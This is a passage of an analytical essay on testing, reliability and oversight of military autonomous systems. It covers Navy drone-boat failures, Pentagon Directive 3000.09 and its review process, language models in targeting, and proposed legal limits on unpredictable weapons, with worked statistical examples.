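| Under tow | The towboat keeps control | Keep the engine off, whatever messages arrive |
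| Near an enemy | The enemy may capture it | Withdraw by a route chosen beforehand |

The time available for a response can be very short. A GARC can travel at 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026), which is about 11.3 metres per second. Suppose that one follows another at a distance of 80 metres and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 32 metres to stop:

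11.3² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 32 m

If the boat ahead stops dead, the follower has 48 metres left, or about four seconds, to detect the stop. If its software waits for five seconds of radio silence before treating the other boat as failed, the boats will collide. At half the speed, the follower would have almost 13 seconds. Slower formations and an automatic distress message are therefore simple ways to make stopping safer.

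These rules also require the boat to detect which situation it is in. After the June accident, engineers made the boats display their current mode prominently and added a physical button to block accidental commands, since a mistaken radio message cannot press it. A sensor on the towing ring could go further by cutting the engine whenever a rope is attached, so that nobody has to remember the button.

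### The case for failing early

Anduril defends its failures as a normal part of development. Chomsky quotes the company as saying "we do fail … a lot" and that the incidents reported in the press are a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. Hart argues in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build* that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield, and that testing to failure helped America build better weapons faster than the Soviet Union. Hart co-wrote the book *Mobilize* with the chief technology officer of Palantir, another defence software company.

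The argument is right that engineers can repair a fault only after they know about it. But a bad programme also produces failures, so a large number of them is not evidence of progress. Better evidence would be a failure rate that falls over successive versions of the same machine in comparable tests. Reliability engineers often describe this with the formula

N = a × tᵇ

where N is the total number of failures after t hours of testing, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. If b is 1, the machine fails as often as ever. If b is below 1, it is improving, and if b is above 1, it is getting worse.

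Suppose a boat fails 16 times in its first 100 hours, or once every 6.25 hours. If the total reaches 32 after 400 hours, b is 0.5, and the formula gives a current rate of one failure every 25 hours. If the total reaches 64 instead, b is 1, and the repairs have not measurably reduced the failure rate. The developer could truthfully say in both cases that the boat had failed often and that it had fixed every fault it found.

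Small numbers of failures can be misleading too. A company might report six failures in 100 launches of one version and two in 100 launches of the next. If both versions were equally reliable, the new one would still have two or fewer of the eight failures about one time in seven. Testers can also lower the failure rate by choosing calmer water.

Anduril's reply gives too little data to show how reliable its systems are. The company says that 13 Army units flew its Ghost X drone for more than 1,200 hours in a year, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of failures. It also says that its Altius drone flew successfully two days after engineers fixed a fault, but one flight is very weak evidence of reliability. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the reported failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. This could be true, but checking it would require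 the total number of failures and the version involved in each.

The argument for failing early is also stronger when only equipment is at risk. The towboat captain was not testing how a GARC behaved under tow. The four sailors complained of safety violations and misleading advice as well as faulty software, and a falling failure rate would not address the first two complaints.

### The programme in late 2026

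The Navy stopped activity for a safety review after the June accident and introduced extra procedures. Rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons, according to Manson. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, and L3Harris defended the safety of its product. The Navy's drone boat procurement office also came under review. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline instead of the promised thousands.

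Despite the accidents, the Navy went from four small drone boats to hundreds during 2025 and created a career path for officers who specialise in uncrewed systems, according to Fletcher (2026) in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*. In July a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise. The Navy planned three new drone boat divisions for January 2026.

Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that a Corsair drone boat helped recover two Americans after a helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, and that three Corsairs attacked an Iranian naval base a month later. These missions are better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration would be, but they are too few to establish reliability. Even if all three boats in the attack succeeded independently, that would show only that reliability is at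 least 37%, at 95% confidence.

The Navy's 2026 guidance also introduced "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which define what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do independently. The levels depend partly on how well the unit can sense its surroundings and work out what matters. A boat's level could change when it leaves harbour or loses a sensor, but only if the Navy makes the level depend on those conditions and the boat can detect them.

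*US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Navy ordered 30 medium-sized drone ships from three companies, including Saronic, at about $40 million each. According to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*, sea trials before the order tested how the vessels perceived their surroundings, navigated under the international rules for preventing collisions, and carried out a long mission. The article gives no failure rates. These skills are relevant given the July collision, but the trials used different vessels from the small boats of 2025.

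On 14 October, a carrier group deployed for the first time with a large drone ship, reportedly the Seahawk, according to SlashGear's *US Navy Deploys First Strike Group Equipped With A 'Large-Size' Drone Ship* (2026). Two weeks later, a federal court found that the Navy had treated another bidder, Saildrone, unfairly. The Vanguard USA's *Court orders Navy to reevaluate Saildrone MUSV bid* (2026) reports that the Navy had 60 days to reconsider the bid, and until then could commit no more than $1.5 billion of the programme's $2.1 billion to production. In November, the Navy's acting manager for robotic systems still promised all 30 ships by the end of 2028, according to Defense Daily's *2028 Target for U.S. Navy to Receive 30 MUSVs*.

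## Testing and review under the United States directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets rules for designing and testing weapons that can find or track targets, and names the officials who must approve the most independent ones. It bans no type of weapon. An unarmed drone boat falls outside the policy, even if it harms the boat towing it. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

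### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whereas a semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to attack the three tanks at a bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of a given model in the valley is autonomous, even if both run the same software.

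Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

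Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Nor do supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, provided that they attack objects rather than people. The last exemption is for non-lethal weapons that disable equipment without physical impact. Applied to weapons from earlier cases, the rules give these results:

| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Robot whose operator aims and fires the gun, like SWORDS | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
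| Drone that strikes a vehicle its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base from missiles under supervision | Supervised and defensive | No |
| Loitering munition that searches for any enemy radar | Autonomous | Yes |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |

The directive exempts some weapons from senior review based on their intended use, regardless of their accident record. The Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft while doing the kind of defensive work that the directive exempts. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards for design, testing and training.

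The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is hardest to draw for missiles that find their target after launch. The directive treats such a missile as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics maximize the probability that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. Suppose an operator selects a column of trucks moving at 30 kilometres per hour, and the launch is then delayed by ten minutes. The column will have moved five kilometres, and the seeker may find other trucks. Although the missile itself has not changed, the operator no longer controls what it will hit.

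In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the separate testing rules. Congress now requires notice of such waivers, under a provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

The 2023 revision clarified the process more than it tightened it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own account, describes the directive's core as unchanged. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and an advisory working group, but no major new limits on development.

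Outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is. As of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to a congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or some had passed in secret.

### What the tests have to establish

Every weapon under the directive must go through verification and validation. Verification checks that a weapon meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real task. A drone that can recognise a rocket launcher from one kilometre away, as its specification requires, passes verification, but it fails validation if the enemy keeps its launchers in barns, where the drone cannot see them.

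The tests must be realistic, and together with training they must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or request more input from the operator. A drone without a radio link cannot request input, so it must break off.

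Limits on time and area can't ensure that the weapon chooses the right target within them. The directive relies on testing for that but sets no required success rate. Under the directive, the services are to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, which it specifies does not mean making a weapon that never attacks.

The directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack. A single success rate would not suit every weapon, because the risk depends on where its users send it. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks one in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets. The chance of a wrongful attack is 0.02% on a desert mission where it meets two vehicles, and 2% on a mission near a city where it meets 200. To make the city mission as safe, engineers would have to cut the drone's error rate by a factor of 100,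 and testers would need about 100 times as many encounters to confirm it. The directive also requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

JSP 936, a 2024 British Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI, covers AI throughout defence, including software for maintenance or office work. The American directive covers weapons, whether or not they use AI. The American policy is therefore a better fit for a missile that chooses targets by simple fixed rules, and the British one for software that only recommends targets to a person.

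### One weapon from requirement to use

Imagine that the Army wants a loitering munition that can find and destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers after losing its radio link. Because it searches for a type of target, it needs both senior reviews. The directive, and ordinary engineering practice, would affect it at every stage of its life:

| Practice | For this munition | What it improves | What it costs |
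|---|---|---|---|
| Stated operating envelope | Daylight, open farmland, at least 2 km visibility | Predictability, by reducing the complexity of the surroundings | Missions in fog, at night or in towns |
| Hazard analysis | Trace how it could attack a civilian lorry | Reliability and knowledge of likely failures | Engineers' time and extra checks in flight |
| Staged tests | Simulation, bench tests, flights without explosives, live attacks | Evidence about reliability and failures | Money and months |
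| Operator training | Crews forecast what it will do on recorded flights | Predictability for the crew | Training time |
| Limits on area and duration | 16 square kilometres for 20 minutes | Predictability of effects | Autonomy, and targets that escape |
| Logging | Record images, labels and decisions | Later estimates of reliability and predictability | Weight, and radio signals an enemy may detect |
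| Retesting | Repeat tests after each software change | Confidence that earlier results still apply | Slower updates |

The operating envelope follows from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive includes. They require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and call for testing within those uses. If visibility is below the two-kilometre limit on a quarter of days, the Army cannot use the munition on those days. It also has to measure visibility before each launch to enforce the limit.

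For the hazard analysis, engineers start with a harm, such as an attack on a lorry carrying pipes, and work back to its possible causes, which may include too few such lorries in the software's training data. Suppose the software mistakes one such lorry in 50 for a launcher, so the engineers make the munition look again from another angle before it attacks. If the two looks fail independently, the error rate falls to one in 2,500. But the pipes look like rocket tubes from both angles, so the same mistake can recur. If half of the mistakes do, the rate falls only to one in 100.

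The second look also makes the munition miss more launchers. If it recognises a real launcher 90% of the time on each look, and the looks are independent, it recognises the launcher on both looks only 81% of the time. The engineers have to choose between fewer wrongful attacks and more successful ones, and senior officials should see the rates of both before they approve development. At that review, they must check that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that plans for realistic testing exist.

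Testing in stages finds some faults cheaply, before expensive live flights begin. If each flight costs $50,000, the 299 successes needed to support 99% reliability cost about $15 million, and finding a wiring fault on the bench saves part of that money. Simulation can test the software against 1,000 pipe lorries before the first flight. The directive also requires analysis of unanticipated "emergent behavior", so testers should fly several munitions together and check, for instance, whether they all choose the same launcher.

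Training can help a crew predict the same munition more accurately. Suppose the munition finds 80% of launchers in the open but 20% of those under trees, and half of the launchers are under trees. A crew that has learned this, and knows which launchers are under trees, can reduce its average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. The directive requires operators and commanders to understand the limitations of a weapon's autonomy, and a forecasting test would show whether they do.

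Before each launch, the commander sets the area and flying time. With one civilian lorry for every two square kilometres, a square with four-kilometre sides contains about eight lorries, and one with two-kilometre sides contains about two. But a launcher driving from the centre at 30 kilometres per hour can leave the larger square in four minutes and the smaller one in two. A safety monitor like the X-62A's can enforce the boundary.

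A munition that destroys itself also destroys its log. It could first send its last image and the label it gave the target to a second drone nearby, but that drone would need its own radio, and the transmission might reveal both positions. The Army could accept these drawbacks on a sample of flights. Without any such records, it could not do the monitoring that the directive requires after a weapon enters service.

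### Retesting and machines that keep learning

After a weapon's initial operational tests, the directive requires appropriate testing of any further change to ensure it has not degraded critical safety features. It places special emphasis on operating states. The munition might have four states, called travel, search, attack and abort. Engineers record which of the 12 possible moves between these states the software allows. Adding a "wait" state raises the number of possible moves to 20. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in the allowed moves may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

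A weapon also needs new senior reviews if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The directive does not specify how large the change must be. Training the software to recognize a new paint scheme probably falls within the original approval, but adding supply trucks to the list of targets probably doesn't.

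A frozen system, which does not learn after release, is easier to test. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded images and compare the results. Suppose the old version gets 200 of 10,000 images wrong and the new one gets 150 wrong, but 60 of those 150 are images that the old one got right. The new version is more reliable, but it may be less predictable for a while because crews know the old mistakes and not the 60 new ones. Readers of a report that gives only the fall from 200 to 150 can't tell that there are new mistakes.

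A system may need retesting even if nobody has changed it. The directive requires monitoring a system's surroundings as well as its design, because the surroundings can also change. For example, an enemy can start covering its launchers with tarpaulins.

Retesting limits how often a team can release updates. At ten flights a day, 299 flights take 30 days. A team that releases a new version every week can make only 70 flights of each, and 70 successes in a row support a reliability of about 96%, not 99%. The team can reuse results for parts it hasn't changed if it can show they don't depend on the changed part. The directive also requires that developers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Thorough retesting delays the correction, so a commander may have to ground the weapon while testers check the repair.

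The directive has no separate rule for weapons that learn continually in the field. Taken literally, its requirement to test any further change would apply each time a weapon learns something. Each reusable drone that learned from its own flights would need its own tests, like the combat-experienced unit in Scherer's example. A practical alternative is to collect data from the drones, retrain one version of the software at a base, test it, freeze it and install it on all of them. Engineers could allow learning in flight for a minor function, such as estimating battery life, if fixed limits on the estimate prevented it from affecting the choice of target.

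Both methods require records of which version flew. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon rules from September 2026 that require teams using AI to write software to record the models, versions and significant datasets. A person must also review AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These rules make a fault easier to trace, but a reviewer can still miss a change's effect in flight.

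### When a language model plans the attack

The directive is harder to apply when the software that plans an attack is separate from the drone that carries it out. In a 2026 demonstration by the American company Scout AI, large language models planned and directed a drone strike that destroyed a truck. Such a system is semi-autonomous if an operator has picked out a particular truck and the software only works out how to reach it, but if the operator describes a type of truck and the software finds one, the system is autonomous and needs senior review before formal development.

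The demonstration would not have needed either approval, because the directive excludes tests and experiments from its definition of fielding, and formal development begins only after a programme has matured its technology. Engineers can therefore learn whether an idea works before seeking approval, but a video of a successful strike does not show that officials have reviewed the weapon.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, a language model could choose targets for ten types of drone, each approved as semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it receives. Those approvals make sense if a person chooses the target, but in this case no operator would have done so, even though the drones themselves had not changed. Treating the model as a weapon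 system would also mean retesting it after an update, since a new version may interpret the same order differently.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in February 2026 that such models are unsuitable for weapons, based on the experience of self-driving cars. The comparison is persuasive because cars operate in easier conditions. A car usually travels on mapped roads, its developers can collect data every day, and other drivers rarely try to deceive it, whereas a weapon can be tested less often and faces an enemy who wants it to fail. The low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured in language models on office tasks also supports her concern.

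The comparison is weaker when a weapon has more time to act. A car that stops in fast traffic may cause a crash, but a drone can usually hold its fire. A language model could also draft a route for a person to check, which is less dangerous than choosing a target. Her argument is therefore stronger against models that select targets or release weapons than against all uses of models in planning.

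Scout AI says it designs its technology to follow American rules of engagement and international norms such as the Geneva Conventions, but only tests can show how often the software does so. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, has welcomed experiments like Scout AI's but warned against confusing demonstrations with fielded weapons that have military-grade reliability and cybersecurity. His view fits the directive, which lets companies experiment early but requires evidence later.

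Reliability was also an issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026 it took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

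The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and by October the company was asking a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Amodei's statement concerns a particular function, so the same model could still be reliable enough to summarise reports. A failure rate for a specific weapon, task and setting would be better evidence for either side than an argument over contract terms.

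### Test capacity and the pressure for speed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied conditions, including unintended ones. It doesn't list predictability, and a machine like Robot A, whose failures follow no known pattern, could still meet a reliability target of 95%.

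The definition of controllability could be more demanding than the 2023 directive, because the definition requires the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A munition that breaks off its attack by itself at the edge of its area can satisfy the directive, but nobody can monitor or correct it once its radio link has failed. The Pentagon would have to decide whether precautions before launch are enough to meet the definition.

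A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn of the risks of a rapid revision (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it compressed testing or limited human judgement, and how the new text would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego). The memorandum still calls for standard test methods and for a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

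NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that envisages more autonomy, with AI starting actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. Both accounts can be true because the doctrine discusses future systems and the official described current ones.

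The directive makes the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for setting standards for realistic tests, approving the test plans of major programmes and directing retests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The services conduct most tests themselves, so the cut did not halve the number of tests, but it left fewer independent experts to notice if a test avoided fog or a contractor left out failed launches.

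There are also gaps in monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress and surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials from four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage. The sample is also too small for precise estimates about the more than 300 AI projects under way. Even if the ten were a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%.

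The division that helps teach these guidelines had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. With 300 projects, that is 100 per person, compared with 30 if all ten posts were filled. The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, so the shortage affects weapons as well as office software.

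Hegseth has also shortened the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo of 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It calls for legal reviews within ten days and temporary approvals where tests suggest low or manageable risk. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay, which is reasonable when enemy drones are attacking a base.

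Reusing a test result saves time without losing evidence if the conditions are the same, but a gun tested in an empty desert may need new tests before it protects a base beside an airport. Many counter-drone weapons fit the directive's defensive exemption, so preventing a repeat of the Patriot losses depends in large part on ordinary safety reviews.

Steckler identifies testing and oversight as barriers to military AI that the Pentagon should modernise rather than remove. He argues that deep cuts to test capacity could discourage soldiers from using AI, because how widely they use it will depend on how much they trust it. The F-16 pilot made a similar point when warning about false alarms from Auto GCAS. A shorter test programme can therefore delay the effective, widespread use of a weapon, even if the first deliveries come sooner.

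Hegseth launched Project Agincourt in September 2026 to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The project's leaders wrote that performance in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems grow and which they cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat provides the adaptive enemy that the directive asks testers to imitate. But it is a poor way to learn how a weapon affects civilians, because it reveals mistakes only after they have harmed someone.

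The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that one joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. The same people would learn quickly from each flight and pass the lessons to crews. But they would also have a reason to approve weapons they were under pressure to deploy, so an independent test office is useful.

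The new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none for testing.

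## Proposals for a legal limit on unpredictable weapons

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces, and a later administration can rewrite it, whereas a treaty would bind every state that joined. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Much of the debate is about whether a weapon can be too unpredictable to use lawfully, and how to tell if it is.

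### Why the law needs foreseeable effects

Existing law covers autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises it as requiring armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. All three duties require a forecast. To judge proportionality, for example, an attacker must compare the expected civilian harm with the anticipated military advantage before the attack, using the information available at the time.

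Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck with a shell that lands within 50 metres of its aim point nine times in ten. She can check what is near the truck, estimate the danger to a house 200 metres away, and choose a smaller shell or wait until the family leaves. If she instead launches a munition that may attack any truck in a valley, she doesn't know which surroundings to check, because the truck it finds may be in an empty field or beside a clinic. She can estimate an average risk for the valley, but she can't wait for people near the target to leave.

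The law is mainly concerned with whether a weapon's effects can be predicted, so understanding its mechanism perfectly is not enough. It does not require certainty, since even ordinary shells scatter. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a distinct and predictable trajectory, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Bullets also miss and ricochet, but a shooter can learn how often and in which directions.

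### Wallach's case for a broad ban

Wallach told the UN talks in April 2016 that only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable. He treated predictability as a matter of degree that could in theory be expressed as a probability. States might differ on how much unpredictability to accept, but he asked them to review the question before their next decision.

Wallach argued that only exhaustive tests can show whether a complex adaptive system will behave in an uncertain way. Each software repair or new feature can change the system's behaviour, so the testers have to start again, and no military can afford this for a weapon that engineers keep upgrading. A weapon that learns in the field is even harder to test, because learning can alter the algorithm itself as well as the information it uses. Wallach concluded that retesting such a weapon is impossible.

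This argument is convincing for weapons that never stop learning. For one that has stopped learning, requiring exhaustive tests is too strict, because no weapon has passed them. A few hundred successful test flights can support a claim of high reliability if they resemble the weapon's missions.

Wallach also used a common definition of risk, the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. Suppose a robot with a machine gun wrongly kills two people once in 100 missions, an average of 0.02 deaths per mission. Suppose also that an autonomous submarine wrongly launches a nuclear missile once in a million patrols and kills 500,000 people, an average of 0.5 deaths per patrol. The submarine makes a fatal mistake 10,000 times less often, but its risk is 25 times higher. Testers could not confirm its error rate either, because they would need about three million patrols without a mistake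 to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

Wallach called for a ban on autonomous ballistic missiles and on autonomous submarines that can launch nuclear warheads, and said it would be foolhardy to field weapons that rewrite their own programming. He also recommended a broad ban, perhaps with a few exceptions. His risk formula supports the broad ban less well, because it gives a low score to a small munition with fixed programming that attacks only radars in an empty area. Wallach answered that even a low-risk weapon will occasionally kill non-combatants, start a conflict or escalate one. Even a small drone could start a war by hitting the wrong ship in peacetime. But a crewed aircraft could do the same, so the danger of escalation is a reason to control where states use such weapons rather than to ban nearly all of them.

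### The Red Cross proposal of 2021

In 2021, the ICRC proposed a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones, which it defined as those whose "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues quote this definition in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under the proposal, armed forces could use other autonomous weapons within limits on the targets, the duration and area of an attack, and the situation. These limits can make a weapon's effects easier to predict without any change to its software.

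The target limit would confine attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus that an army uses to carry soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank almost never changes status in this way. If an army has used 20 buses and already returned five, a munition that attacks one of the 20 at random has a 25% chance of hitting a civilian bus, even if it recognises buses perfectly.

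A limit on duration gives the surroundings less time to change. If civilian vehicles enter an empty area at random, one every 40 minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives is 22% within ten minutes and 95% within two hours. A limit on area reduces the number of things the weapon could attack. With 16 equally likely targets, the user has four bits of uncertainty about which one the weapon will attack. If a smaller area contains only two, the uncertainty falls to one bit, and the user has time to examine the surroundings of both.

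Limits on the situation would keep these weapons away from civilians altogether, for example by allowing their use only far out at sea. But all these limits depend on good information. A ten-minute limit doesn't help much if the commander wrongly believed the area was empty at the start.

The ICRC does not think such limits would make weapons that target people acceptable. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces and criminals could acquire them.

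### Reducing risk and grading it

Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a spectrum, so a law can't easily separate predictable weapons from unpredictable ones. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon or component might be acceptable if it could do hardly any harm. Both points support grading weapons by risk.

Writing about AI in national security in 2022, Taddeo and colleagues favoured a rule from British safety law that requires people to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". British regulators treat some risks as unacceptable and others as broadly acceptable. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and the operator must keep reducing them until the cost of a further step would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

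Suppose a single-use munition meets eight civilian lorries on each mission and attacks one in 100 of those it meets. Such munitions would wrongly attack a lorry on about eight missions in 100. A thermal camera would add $2,000 to each munition and cut that to two in 100. That is $200,000 for 100 munitions, or about $33,000 for each wrongful attack prevented, so the rule would almost certainly require the camera. A radar that added $50,000 to each munition and prevented one of the two remaining wrongful attacks would cost $5 million per attack prevented, and lawyers could argue about whether that was disproportionate.

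The rule gives designers a continuing reason to improve a weapon, but someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable regardless of cost. It also puts a monetary value on civilian lives, and the army that pays for an improvement such as a camera is not the one whose civilians are at risk.

Blanchard and colleagues instead adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It has four components, which for this munition might be:

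- **Hazard:** the size of the explosive and the chance that the software mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher.
- **Exposure:** the eight lorries and anyone near them.
- **Vulnerability:** drivers who have no warning and no other road.
- **Response:** safeguards such as a boundary, a time limit or a way to stop the attack.

The assessors use these to judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and then look up the rating in a matrix:

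| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The munition without the camera has a 7.7% chance of attacking a civilian lorry on one mission (1 − 0.99⁸). The chance of at least one such attack rises to 55% over ten missions and 87% over 25. If the assessors call the death of a driver "serious", the same munition's risk is negligible for one mission, high for ten and extreme for 25. A manufacturer will want to assess one mission, while people in the valley care about the whole campaign.

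Changing the severity label from "serious" to "major" also raises the rating for a single mission from negligible to low. The assessors must also judge how good their evidence is. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a low probability based on weak knowledge could count the same as a higher probability based on strong knowledge. If the 7.7% figure came from a handful of flights in clear weather, the assessors might move the munition one column to the right, where a serious harm is rated high. A small doubt about the evidence can take a weapon from negligible to high because the "serious" row has no "low" rating.

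The matrix also works badly for Wallach's submarine. It would rate the submarine low even with a 15% chance of a wrongful nuclear launch, because the harm is major but the likelihood is below 0.2. Multiplying probability by consequence would avoid this. Blanchard and colleagues offer their matrix only as a starting point and mention continuous scales as one way to refine it.

A rating does not show whether anyone should accept the risk. For this, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

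(harm to a legal principle × weight of the principle) ÷ (importance of the military aim × weight of the aim)

A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours using the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues don't supply numbers because any choice could look arbitrary. Suppose the two weights are equal and the harm to the principle of distinction scores 4. If destroying the rocket launchers scores 2, the result is 2, which favours restriction. A government whose city is under rocket fire might score their destruction at 16, which would lower the result to 0.25. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of states, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian groups to settle such judgements, but acknowledge that it is hard to define a global community that could do so.

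### Objections to a legal limit

Any ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to apply because there is no agreed unit or threshold for predictability. Entropy, forecast scores and failure rates can rank the same weapons differently, and "sufficiently predicted" doesn't specify a number for any of them. UNIDIR's *The Black Box, Unlocked* calls for standard metrics, which would at least let two states compare test results. Metrics would not set the threshold, but the law of war already relies on terms without numbers, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm. States could also set separate thresholds for particular mistakes, such as the share of civilian vehicles that a weapon may attack in a specified test. They would then have to trust each other's tests or let outsiders observe the testing.

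Human soldiers are unpredictable too. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car that a calmer one would let through, and no treaty forbids deploying frightened soldiers. If soldiers wrongly fired at two cars in 100 and a machine at one, banning the machine would mean ten extra wrongful attacks for every 1,000 cars. The comparison should therefore use evidence about both people and machines doing the same task. Average error rates aren't the only consideration, because identical machines can all fail on the same day, while soldiers tend to make their mistakes separately. A court can also punish a soldier but not a machine.

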